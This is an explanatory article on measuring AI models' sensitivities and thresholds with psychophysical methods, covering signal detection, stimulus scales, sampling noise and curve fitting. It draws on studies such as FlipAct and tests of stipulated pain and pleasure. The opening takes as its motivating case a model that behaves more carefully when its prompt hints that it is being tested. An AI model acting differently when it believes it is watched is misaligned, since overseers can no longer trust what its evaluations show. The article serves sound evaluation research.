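# Psychophysical methods for measuring the sensitivities and thresholds of AI systems

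## What psychophysics measures and how it applies to a model

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how an observer's responses depend on a stimulus. An experimenter varies one property of the stimulus in controlled steps, such as the brightness of a light or the weight of an object, and records the observer's response at each step. The results show how strong the stimulus must be before the observer responds, and how sharply the responses change around that point. Psychologists developed these methods on people in the nineteenth century and later applied them to animals. Researchers now also apply them to AI systems, including image classifiers and large language models.

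Suppose a language model behaves more carefully when its prompt hints that it is being tested. How strong must the hint be before the behaviour changes? And if a model doesn't change its behaviour despite a fairly plain hint, is it unable to notice the hint or unwilling to act on it? "Notice" and "unwilling" are shorthand for two quantities that an experimenter can compute from response counts.

An ordinary accuracy score does not separate sensitivity from criterion. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a benchmark that tests whether a model calls an external software tool when it should. Their balanced accuracies, which weight the should-call and should-not-call cases equally, are 0.65 and 0.64, so they tell the cases apart about equally well. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool, even when it should,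 while Phi-3.5-mini calls it on most examples, including many where it should not. To do better on this benchmark, gemma-2-9b should call the tool more often and Phi-3.5-mini less often.

### The concepts in a small example

Suppose an experimenter writes five versions of a prompt, four containing a cue at different strengths and one with no cue, and presents each version many times to three models. The invented figures below show the share of trials on which each model changes its behaviour.

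| | Level 0 (no cue) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Model B | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Model C | 16% | 31% | 50% | 69% | 84% |

The columns are stimulus levels, which are values on an ordered scale of the property that the experimenter varies. The response is the change in behaviour. Each row, drawn as a curve, is a psychometric function, which gives the probability of a response at each level. The threshold is the level at which the curve reaches a stated probability, here 50%. Model A has a threshold of 1, and Models B and C both have a threshold of 2. The choice of 50% is a convention, which Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023) call arbitrary in their methods chapter, *Psychophysics*. The slope is how steeply the curve rises near the threshold.

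The guess rate and the lapse rate describe the two ends of the curve. The guess rate is the response probability with no signal, which is 16% for Model A. The lapse rate is the share of errors that remains however strong the signal is. Model A's lapse rate is 0%, but it would be 5% if the curve had levelled off at 95%.

The table shows that Models B and C behave differently despite their matching thresholds. Model B almost never responds without a cue, while Model C responds on 16% of the trials with no cue. Model B's curve also climbs faster than Model C's.

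Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, explains the difference by assuming that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence that the signal is present. The amount fluctuates from trial to trial, even when the stimulus stays the same, so trials without a signal sometimes yield more evidence than trials with one. The observer responds whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, called the criterion. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence with a signal and the average without one, measured in standard deviations of the evidence.

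The table follows this recipe. Each step in the cue adds one unit of evidence for Models A and B, and half a unit for Model C. Models A and C respond when the evidence is one unit above its no-cue average, while Model B requires two. Model B is therefore as sensitive as Model A but has a stricter criterion, so its curve is Model A's curve moved one level to the right. Model C has the same criterion as Model A but half the sensitivity. Models B and C both have a threshold of 2, Model B because of its stricter criterion and Model C because of its lower sensitivity.

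The trials with no cue make this diagnosis possible. A response when the signal is present is a hit, and a response when it is absent is a false alarm. Hits alone cannot distinguish an observer who detects the signal from one who responds to everything, yet relying on them is still surprisingly common in memory research, according to Wixted (2026) in *Signal Detection Theory*. Percent correct does not solve the problem either. If half the trials carry no cue and half carry the cue at level 2, Model A is right on 84% of them, Model B on 74% and Model C on 67%. These scores place Model B closer to Model C than to Model A, even though A and B are equally sensitive. Wixted describes a similar case with the opposite bias, in which two people with equally good memories score 84% and 74% on a memory test because the lower scorer is too ready to call a face familiar.

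### From Weber to signal detection

The German physiologist Ernst Weber was comparing pairs of weights and pairs of drawn lines by the 1840s, according to Dzhafarov and Colonius's essay on the origins of psychophysics. He found that the smallest difference people can detect is a roughly constant fraction of the starting amount. Someone who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change from 100 grams will need about 4 extra grams at 200.

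Gustav Fechner, who coined the word "psychophysics", built a theory of measurement on Weber's law in his 1860 *Elements of Psychophysics*. He proposed that the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus, measured relative to the threshold, which he took to be the point where sensation begins. He also insisted that the methods of measurement remain valid where Weber's law fails, so they can be used to measure a language model's threshold without assuming that the model obeys the law.

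Fechner's more lasting idea was to treat errors of judgment as the product of random variation inside the observer. A person holding 20 grams in one hand and 18 in the other will sometimes judge the lighter weight to be the heavier. As Wixted explains, the frequency of such mistakes then measures how far apart the two sensations lie. This idea changed the meaning of the threshold. If the same stimulus sometimes produces a response and sometimes does not, there is no sharp point at which detection begins, and the threshold becomes an agreed point on a curve that relates stimulus strength to the probability of a response.

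In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone extended this reasoning to properties with no physical unit. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he takes the proportion of times a judge prefers one specimen of handwriting to another and converts it into a distance on a scale of excellence. This matters for language models because the suspiciousness of a prompt, like the excellence of handwriting, has no natural unit.

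Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, analysed the detection of faint lights as a decision made on uncertain information. David Green and John Swets set out the mature theory in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, which papers on language models still cite.

### The three classical methods

Fechner's three procedures remain the starting point for choosing which stimulus levels to present.

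In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter chooses a set of levels beforehand and presents each one many times in random order. *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues, 2022) suggests five to nine levels, from one that observers never detect to one that they always detect. The method measures the whole psychometric function and is reputed to give the most reliable thresholds. However, it is slow and requires a patient observer, and many trials fall too far from the threshold to be informative.

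In the method of limits, the experimenter starts well below the threshold and raises the level until the observer responds, then starts well above it and lowers the level until the responses stop. The experimenter averages these turning points over several runs to estimate the threshold. The method is quick, but because successive trials are similar, observers can grow used to the stimulus, or anticipate when it should appear and report it early. Experimenters can mix in catch trials, which contain no signal, to find out how often observers report early.

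In the method of adjustment, the observer changes the stimulus until it is just detectable. This is even faster, but it measures only one point on the psychometric curve.

The classical methods have different strengths and weaknesses when the observer is an AI model. The main objection to the method of constant stimuli is the burden on the observer, but a model does not tire. The method of limits is risky if all the trials take place in one conversation, because the weaker cues stay in the model's context and may affect its response to the stronger ones. If every trial gets a fresh conversation, the order of the levels no longer matters to the model, and an ascending series becomes a way to decide when to stop testing. The method of adjustment would require the model to edit its own stimulus, so the result would depend on its editing skill. When trials take a lot of time or compute, as when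 each one is a long task for an AI agent, experimenters use staircases, which set the next stimulus level based on the preceding responses.

### Yes/no and forced-choice tasks

The experimenter also chooses what the observer does on each trial. In a yes/no task, the observer gets one stimulus and reports whether it contains the signal. The answer depends on the observer's criterion for saying yes as well as on sensitivity, so two observers with the same eyesight can produce different thresholds.

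In a forced-choice task, the observer gets two or more alternatives, exactly one of which contains the signal, and must say which. The observer picks the alternative with the most evidence, so the answer doesn't depend on a criterion for saying "yes". Hexley and colleagues describe the format as free of response bias by design, provided that the experimenter randomises the signal's position. Nichols and colleagues more cautiously call the bias minimal. Guessing between two alternatives gives 50% correct, so experimenters set the threshold higher, often at 75%, and cannot compare it directly with a yes/no threshold. Nichols and colleagues also extend the term "forced choice" to any task with predefined answers, including a plain yes or no.

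Each format addresses a different half of the opening question. Testing whether a model changes its behaviour when a cue appears is a yes/no task, even if nobody asks the model a question, because it gets one prompt and either responds or does not. A forced-choice version would show the model two prompts and ask which one contains the cue. If the model chooses correctly almost every time but never changes its behaviour when the cue appears, inability to detect the cue probably doesn't explain the lack of change. This inference is uncertain because the forced-choice question directs the model to look for a cue, and the model may not use the same distinction when it is doing another task.

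### The model as observer

Hexley and colleagues allow that a computational algorithm can be a psychophysical observer, and *Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) had already reported measurements of visual thresholds in a game-playing agent. For a language model, the stimulus is usually text. The model receives a prompt and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. As Ye, Jin and colleagues explain in *Large language model psychometrics* (2025), the program then either draws a token at random according to these probabilities or takes the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

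A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 60% and "No" 40% at temperature 1, it answers "Yes" on about 60 trials in 100. The probability of "Yes" rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 55% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable answer, which here is "Yes", so the curve for a single item (one distinct prompt or task) jumps from 0% to 100% at some stimulus level. A gradual curve under greedy decoding must come from differences between items.

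Temperature is part of the experimental conditions, so experimenters should fix and report it. It does more than add noise to a fixed answer. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), a study of three language models answering factual questions, found that one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% at temperature 0.1 to 33.6% at temperature 2.0.

Researchers must also convert the model's text into responses they can count. A simple rule can score a one-word answer. For a refusal or a change of plan, researchers often use a second model to classify the output, and this grader's mistakes affect the measured curve. If the grader misses one response in five, the curve levels off at 80%, just as it would if the model under study had a lapse rate of 20%. Simple rules also make mistakes. Cacioli scored answers by matching them against lists of accepted ones, and a human check of 1,200 judgments put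 the rate of correct answers marked wrong at 30.1%. Most of these errors were caused by long-winded answers and incomplete lists.

Models are easier to test than people in some ways. Psychologists give people practice trials, steady their heads with chin rests and worry about what they remember from the last trial. With a model, each trial can be a new conversation, although the model keeps what it learned in training, which may include the test items. Experimenters can also run many trials on little hardware. Cacioli ran 168,000 on one graphics card. For short answers, the experimenter can sometimes read the response probability directly. One hundred samples from the model that says "Yes" 60% of the time would give an estimate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, whereas the token probabilities give the figure in a single pass. This isn't possible when a company withholds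 the probabilities, and it is of little use when the response is a long chain of reasoning or actions.

Cacioli treats the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence itself, which psychologists can only infer in people. Cacioli calls this mapping "functional, not literal". A person in a detection experiment judges a stimulus they are given, whereas the model in this design writes the answer whose probability serves as the evidence.

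Psychophysical procedures need only stimuli and responses, so they require no assumptions about experience, although Fechner did hope to measure sensation. Thurstone left readers free to call the process behind a judgment "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical", since the mathematics is the same in each case. Ferrets cannot describe what they hear, yet the experiments in *Signal detection in animal psychoacoustics* yielded psychometric functions for them, with thresholds that agreed between the method of limits and the method of constant stimuli. Researchers can study language models in the same way. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) describes tests in which models estimate lengths, locations, distances and durations, and the experimenters infer the models' strategies from behaviour alone. Saying that a model "notices" a cue means that its responses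 differ reliably with and without the cue.

### Psychophysics and psychometrics

Psychometrics uses tests to measure psychological attributes such as intelligence or personality. It is easily confused with psychophysics because the names are similar and the term "psychometric function" belongs to psychophysics. Psychophysics places stimuli on a scale, finding for example that a cue is strong enough to change Model B's behaviour half the time, while psychometrics places test takers on a scale, finding for example that Model B is more cautious than most models. Ye and colleagues review a large body of psychometric work in which researchers give language models questionnaires and ability tests and ask whether the scores are stable and mean what they appear to mean.

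Psychophysics and psychometrics share much of their mathematics. In item response theory, a family of statistical models for test scores, the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In psychophysics, a curve of the same shape depends on the gap between the stimulus level and the observer's threshold. Both fields also use Thurstone's method of scaling by paired comparison. Many studies of AI systems combine the two approaches by measuring a threshold for each of several models and then ranking the models by it. The quality of such a ranking is limited by the quality of the stimulus scale.

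## Choosing what to vary and what counts as a trial

Before collecting data, the experimenter must choose the stimulus levels and decide what counts as one trial. Both choices are fairly obvious in a test of eyesight, where the levels are brightnesses and a trial is one flash of light. With a language model, a poor choice of either can spoil the measurement.

On a good scale, each higher level contains more of the property being varied, and nothing else changes between levels. For example, an alarming word should not appear only at the top level, because the system could respond to the word itself. The levels should also cover enough range to move the response rate from near its lowest value to near its highest.

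### Four kinds of stimulus scale

On a physical scale, an instrument or formula sets each level, without relying on an observer's judgment. The usual examples for vision models are image contrast and the amount of random noise in an image. The order of the levels is certain, and they can range from a blank screen to a perfect image. However, changing one property can also change another. For instance, darkening the light parts of an image to lower its contrast also lowers its average brightness. Text has few physical scales, but one is the number of words between a cue and the end of a prompt.

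On a stipulated scale, the experimenter states the level in the prompt, for instance by telling the model that a penalty ranks 7 out of 10. This is easy to do, and only a number or an adverb changes between levels. However, the order holds only if the model treats the numbers or adverbs as the experimenter intends.

On a rated scale, people or models judge how much of the property each item contains. They can compare items in pairs, as Thurstone's judges did, or apply a rubric. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) provides 18 rubrics that grade the demands of a task from 0 to "5+", with three example tasks for each level. A language model applied them to 16,108 test questions, and the researchers compared its ratings with human ones. Two of the rubrics cover features that make a task harder without demanding more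 ability. One is volume. If a model gets 95% of simple additions right, it will pass a question that requires ten correct additions only about 60% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. A difficulty scale that mixed long questions with hard ones would therefore vary two properties at once.

Averaging over several model raters helps less than one might expect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine model judges from seven families made such similar errors on a text classification task that they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

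A computed scale uses a rule to calculate the level from the item's known properties. Anyone can check the calculation, but the calculated level may have little effect on the model's responses.

| Scale | Example | What fixes the order | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Image contrast | Measurement | A second property changes too |
| Stipulated | "Pain ranked 7" out of 10 | The experimenter's statement | The model reads the levels differently |
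| Rated | Severity of a request | Judgments by people or models | Raters share errors or mix properties |
| Computed | How far an action improves a situation | A rule | The rule's quantity doesn't drive the response |

Experimenters can also calibrate the difficulty of items from other models' responses, which is useful for adaptive testing.

### Stipulated pain and pleasure

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested nine language models on a short game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximise points. In the pain version, the prompt says that choosing 3 also causes momentary pain of a stated intensity. In the pleasure version, it says that choosing 2 also causes pleasure. The threshold is the intensity at which the model chooses 3 only half the time. Keeling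 and colleagues do not present the game as a test of whether models feel anything.

The prompts gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or as one of eight phrases, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (for pain) or "exhilarating" (for pleasure). Each version ran 50 times at temperature 1. With numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was slight and mostly avoided it when the pain was strong. With phrases, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ clearly switched, and Command R+ went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Command R+ also chose "extremely mild" pleasure more readily than "mild" pleasure. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in about three-quarters of the runs with "extremely intense" pain, but in fewer than a tenth of those with "excruciating" pain.

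Keeling and colleagues conclude that the models did not register the intended differences between the phrases. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, suggest that the word "extremely" may make even "extremely mild" look severe. A regression that codes the phrases as 1 to 8 assumes that they are in order and equally spaced, so its threshold means little if the model orders them differently. Numerical intensities avoid this problem, but the points and the intensities are then both small whole numbers in the same prompt, so a model could switch choices by comparing digits.

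The range of pain levels was also a problem. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level of both scales, and *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) reports near-complete avoidance in Gemma-2-9B. For these models, the game shows only that the threshold lies below the lowest level tested. An experimenter could look for a usable range by raising the number of points at stake.

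Scoring can also distort the curve. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure, and each refusal counts in the regressions as giving up the third point. The fitted curve then looks like a growing preference for pleasure, even though the model is declining to play.

Keeling and colleagues' control prompt didn't mention pain or pleasure, and every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. That shows the models could play the game, but not how they respond to the mere mention of pain. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore added a proper catch trial, a level 0 that keeps the wording of the penalty but sets its intensity to zero. They also replaced pain and pleasure with outcomes specific to AI systems: reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight, deletion and, as the one reward, free time. Of 48 combinations of model and outcome, 23 showed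 a statistically significant effect of intensity and 15 had a threshold inside the tested range. The researchers judged only five to be coherent trade-offs. The scale may explain some of the flat curves, because a deletion ranked 4 out of 10 is much harder to understand than a 40% cut in computing capacity.

### A computed scale: FlipAct

Dong and colleagues built FlipAct to measure when models judge an action to be warranted, using the same scale for every model. Each question describes a physical situation, gives the goal of returning it to normal, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The model answers Yes or No.

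The state of the situation is a whole number *v*, with 0 as normal. The adverbs "slightly", "very" and "dangerously" stand for distances of 1, 2 and 3 from normal. A tool has a direction δ, which is +1 or −1, and a magnitude μ from 1 to 3, so using it changes the state from *v* to *v* + δμ. The evidence score is the amount by which the tool brings the situation closer to normal:

ΔU = |*v*| − |*v* + δμ|

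The correct answer is Yes when ΔU is above zero. Many of the questions form 2 × 2 quads, which pair two tools with two states so that each tool helps in one state and harms in the other:

| | Humidifier (δμ = +2) | Industrial dehumidifier (δμ = −3) |
|---|---|---|
| Very dry room (*v* = −2) | 2 − 0 = +2, Yes | 2 − 5 = −3, No |
| Dangerously wet room (*v* = +3) | 3 − 5 = −2, No | 3 − 0 = +3, Yes |

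All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the room needs. A model that answers Yes whenever a useful tool is present gets half of them wrong. The score is 0 when a tool overshoots. For example, an ice bath turns a slightly hot body into a slightly cold one, so the answer is No.

Language models annotated the tools' properties, and the rule computed every answer. The main set has 1,880 questions, split evenly between Yes and No answers for each situation. To check whether the wording gave away the answers, Dong and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words of the questions, and it did no better than chance on new situations and tools. The annotated magnitudes are less certain. A model from another family assigned the same magnitude to only about two-thirds of the tools, and differed by one step on the rest.

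The researchers then fitted a logistic curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(ΔU − τ)))

The slope *a* measures sensitivity. The threshold τ is the score at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. Since the correct boundary is zero for every model, Dong and colleagues treat τ as the model's criterion and call a model conservative if τ is positive. But in their data, τ closely follows the criterion divided by the sensitivity, so a less sensitive model gets a more extreme τ for the same criterion.

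The study covered 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Within a family, larger models were generally more sensitive. Of the 39 models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, 21 had a τ that was precise enough to use and fell within the range of the scores. Eighteen of these 21 were conservative, answering Yes less often than the rule warrants. In a few, most of the effect was a preference for the word "No". Errors in the annotated magnitudes don't explain the result, because simulated errors of the observed size moved τ towards Yes.

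The most useful lesson for other experimenters comes from the raw response rates. These are the medians over the 21 models:

| ΔU | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Yes answers | 14% | 17% | 13% | 40% | 43% | 52% | 46% |

The models responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. The rate of Yes answers jumps between −1 and 0 and is roughly flat on either side. No model answered Yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. A logistic curve has to keep rising, so the curve for Qwen3-8B, with *a* = 0.44 and τ = 2.78, predicts 31% Yes at +1 and 52% at +3. A plain step predicted held-out answers about as well as the logistic curve did. In nine of the 21 models, the observed rate never reached 50%, so τ marks a crossing that exists only in the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank of τ.

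A perfect answerer would also produce a step, between 0 and +1, so a step is not a defect in the models. A gradual curve would appear only if small improvements were harder to judge than large ones, as faint lights are harder to see than bright ones. The scale's levels are in order and free of giveaway wording, but most are redundant for these models. Plotting the raw rates before fitting a curve would reveal such redundancy in any experiment.

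The two fitted numbers can move separately despite the step. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by steering, or adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. On a benchmark of tool calls, steering raised Mistral-Small-24B's rate of calling from 37% to 55%. All five steered models moved towards acting, but one model's shift did not hold up on separate examples. The researchers chose steering strengths that kept sensitivity within 25% of its original value, so sensitivity stayed stable partly because of how they chose the strengths.

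Their distillation experiment is a better test. They trained four models to imitate their own steered copies on half of the FlipAct questions, then tested them without steering on the other half. Qwen3-8B's τ fell from +2.33 to −2.11, while its slope went from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the margin of error. The other three models also moved towards acting, and none showed a significant change in sensitivity, though the data for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Much of the shift on FlipAct was towards the word "Yes", but it also carried over to two benchmarks that don't use Yes/No answers.

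### Judging stimuli one at a time or together

A model's response to a stimulus level can also depend on which other levels it sees. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) asked models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). It fitted a power curve to the ratings, in which the rating grows with the amount raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 gives a straight line, while an exponent of 0.2 means a tenfold increase in money multiplies the rating by only 1.6.

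Two models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, rated the amounts under three conditions. When each amount had its own prompt, the exponents were about 0.16 to 0.20. When the prompt also contained the model's earlier ratings, they were between 0.34 and 0.56. When all the amounts appeared in one list, they were 0.87 to 0.98, so the ratings rose almost linearly with the amounts. In a second experiment, with changes in stock prices, the exponents for the three conditions fell in the same order.

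With separate prompts, both models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, but with a list, the difference disappeared for gpt-5-nano and reversed for kimi-k2.5.

The list condition also changes the response format, because the model writes all its ratings in one answer. Marks and Vollberg point out that the condition with earlier ratings kept the one-at-a-time format and still straightened the curve, so the format cannot be the whole explanation. That condition also lengthened the prompt, but it is hard to see why length alone would straighten the curve.

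An experimenter should present stimuli the way the model will receive them in use. A deployed model usually sees a single request, without milder and stronger versions beside it, so a threshold measured with one stimulus per prompt is more relevant. Presenting stimuli together may be better for building a scale from ratings, because it spreads the ratings more evenly over the range.

### Where the randomness comes from

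The simplest definition of a trial is one prompt and one response. A second trial at the same stimulus level may give a different response because the model samples different tokens (sampling noise), because the experimenter has reworded the prompt, or because the trial uses a different item, such as another tool and another room. In FlipAct, rewording "a wise choice" to phrases such as "the right tool" or "makes sense" lowered the median τ by 0.08 to 0.87 on a scale from −3 to +3.

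Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling noise, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this to rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server often processes several users' prompts in one batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference determines which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

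Nagisettygari (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found the effect eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, two common formats for storing numbers. The effect also happened to vanish at certain prompt lengths, so identical answers in a quick repeat test don't guarantee identical answers at other lengths. Some differences remain even when requests run one at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) traces some of these to caching, in which the server reuses stored computations for the opening of a prompt. This matters in psychophysics because prompts for different stimulus levels often share a long opening, which may be new to the server on the first trial and cached on later ones.

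These small disturbances matter most near the threshold. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them in token probabilities and found them negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Experimenters can reduce their effect by running every level on the same hardware and software and by mixing the levels in random order, so that a change in the server's load doesn't coincide with a change in level.

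### Items and repeated samples

Suppose an experimenter writes 50 prompts at one stimulus level and samples each 20 times. The resulting 1,000 responses are not 1,000 independent trials, because some prompts nearly always produce the behavior being measured and others hardly ever do.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the responses to one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different prompts, and 1 if every prompt always gives the same response. Take ρ = 0.5 and an overall response rate of 50%. Two responses to the same prompt then agree 75% of the time, compared with 50% for responses to different prompts. With *N* responses in total and *m* per prompt, the standard formula is:

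effective trials = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) = 1,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 95

The standard error of the response rate is therefore about 5.1 percentage points, where a calculation from 1,000 independent trials would give 1.6. More sampling barely helps. However many times the experimenter samples a prompt, it is never worth more than 1/ρ trials, which is two in this case, so 50 prompts can't exceed 100. Writing more prompts helps a great deal:

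| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Total responses | Effective trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 95 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.5 is at the low end of what Zhang and Martinez (2025) measured in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*. They had seven open models judge whether an answer matched a reference answer, ten times per item at temperature 0.7. On the set where half the answers were correct, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Answers were similarly stable in FlipAct, where 93% to 100% stayed the same when Dong and colleagues reran nine models with a new random seed.

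The right count also depends on the claim. The figure of 95 applies if the 50 prompts represent all the prompts the experimenter might have written. If the claim concerns only those 50 prompts, the differences between them no longer contribute error, and the standard error falls to about 1.1 points.

Published results can leave it unclear what counts as a trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a safety disclosure that reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled for each. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. The rate per response matters because users receive responses, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be between 0.24% and 1.2%.

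Prompts can also come in families, as when an experimenter fills in one template many times. The same formula applies, with the family in place of the prompt. Accounting for families does not always change the results much. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark with several items per source document or topic, recalculated its intervals by resampling whole sources, and none of its conclusions changed. Accurate intervals are harder to get when there are few families. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that, of several methods for clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size.

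Repeated samples still help show why a curve is gradual. Suppose each of the 50 prompts exists in a version for every stimulus level. One sample per version gives only the pooled curve, but 20 are enough to draw a rough curve for each prompt. The pooled curve may rise gently because every prompt's curve does, or because each prompt jumps from 0% to 100% at a different level. In the second case, the pooled slope measures how much the prompts differ and is weak evidence of how the model responds to any one of them.

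## Fitting a response curve and reading off a threshold

The raw result of an experiment is a response rate at each stimulus level. Fitting a curve to these rates smooths out chance variation and gives a threshold that can fall between two tested levels. The usual formula is

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

Here P(x) is the probability of a response at stimulus level x, and F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ sets the bottom of the curve, and the lapse rate λ lowers the top to 1 − λ. With γ = 0.10 and λ = 0.05, for example, the curve runs from 10% to 95%. The parameter α moves the curve left or right, and β controls how steeply it rises.

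Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function I*, treat F as the part that describes the mechanism under study, and γ and λ as nuisances that come from guessing and inattention. For a language model, γ and λ can be worth studying too. A high λ, for instance, may mean that the model sometimes refuses the task.

In a forced-choice task, γ is the chance of guessing correctly, which is 0.5 with two alternatives. In a yes/no task, the experimenter has to measure γ. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, note that experimenters habitually set γ to zero in yes/no tasks, often without checking, and warn that a wrong value can bias the threshold.

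There are several choices for F. The logistic function is

F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − α)))

and reaches 50% at x = α. The Weibull function, common in studies of vision, is

F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β), for x ≥ 0

and reaches 63% at x = α. Its 50% point is α(ln 2)^(1/β). The Weibull function suits quantities with a true zero, such as image contrast. It is a poor choice for a stipulated scale, because renumbering the levels from 1–10 to 0–9 would change the shape of the fitted curve. Renumbering only shifts a logistic curve.

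The two functions also use β differently, so a β of 2 from one study may not match a β of 2 from another. *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data* (Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by reporting the curve's width, the distance between the levels where F reaches 5% and 95%.

### A worked fit

Suppose a model gives 2, 6, 20, 34 and 38 responses out of 40 at levels 1 to 5. The experimenter sets γ and λ to zero and fits a logistic curve.

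| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed responses out of 40 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 34 | 38 |
| Response rate | 5% | 15% | 50% | 85% | 95% |
| Responses on the fitted curve | 1.6 | 6.8 | 20.0 | 33.2 | 38.4 |

The standard method is maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed counts most probable. If k of the n trials at a level produce a response, the quantity to maximise is

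Σ [k ln P(x) + (n − k) ln(1 − P(x))]

where the sum runs over the levels. A computer tries different values of α and β until it can't raise this total any further. Here it settles on α = 3 and β ≈ 1.59. The observed counts are about 200 times more probable with that slope than with β = 1.

To find the level where this curve reaches a probability p, solve P(x) = p:

x = α + ln(p / (1 − p)) / β

For p = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the 50% threshold is 3. For p = 0.75 the logarithm is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so the 75% point is 3 + 1.10/1.59 ≈ 3.69. The curve's slope at its midpoint is β/4, or about 40 percentage points per level, and its width is about 3.7 levels.

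### What an ignored lapse rate does to the slope

Setting λ to zero can badly distort a fit, because the curve then has to approach 100% at high levels. A single miss where the curve predicts nearly 100% is extremely improbable, so the fitting program flattens the whole curve to make the miss more probable.

Wichmann and Hill give an example in which an observer completes six blocks of a two-alternative task, with 50 trials per block. The observer answers the first 49 trials of the final block correctly, and the curve fitted at that point has a gradient of 1.045 at its threshold. If the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrongly, the gradient falls to 0.560. If the fit also estimates λ, the gradient after the same wrong guess is 1.062, almost unchanged.

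The same thing can happen when a grader scores a language model's output. Suppose an experimenter tests the model from the worked example at levels 1 to 7, but the grader misses one response in ten. The expected counts, rounded to whole numbers, are 1, 6, 18, 30, 35, 36 and 36 out of 40.

| | Slope β | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Curve that generated the counts (λ = 0.1) | 1.59 | 3.14 |
| Fit with λ fixed at 0 | 0.99 | 3.41 |
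| Fit that estimates λ | about 1.7 | 3.14 |

Ignoring the lapses makes the model look much less sensitive to the cue than it is. A report should also state how it defines the threshold, because F and P give different values in the table. The midpoint of F is still at level 3, but P reaches 50% only at 3.14, because the grader's misses lower the whole curve. Wichmann and Hill read their thresholds from F, but finding the level at which the recorded response rate reaches 50% requires P.

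In Wichmann and Hill's simulations, fixing the lapse rate λ at zero made the estimated slopes up to 30% too shallow. Collecting more trials only narrowed the confidence interval around the wrong value. Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating λ but limiting it to between 0 and 0.06, since a trained person shouldn't lapse more often than that. That limit is too tight for language models, whose refusals and grading errors can easily exceed 6%.

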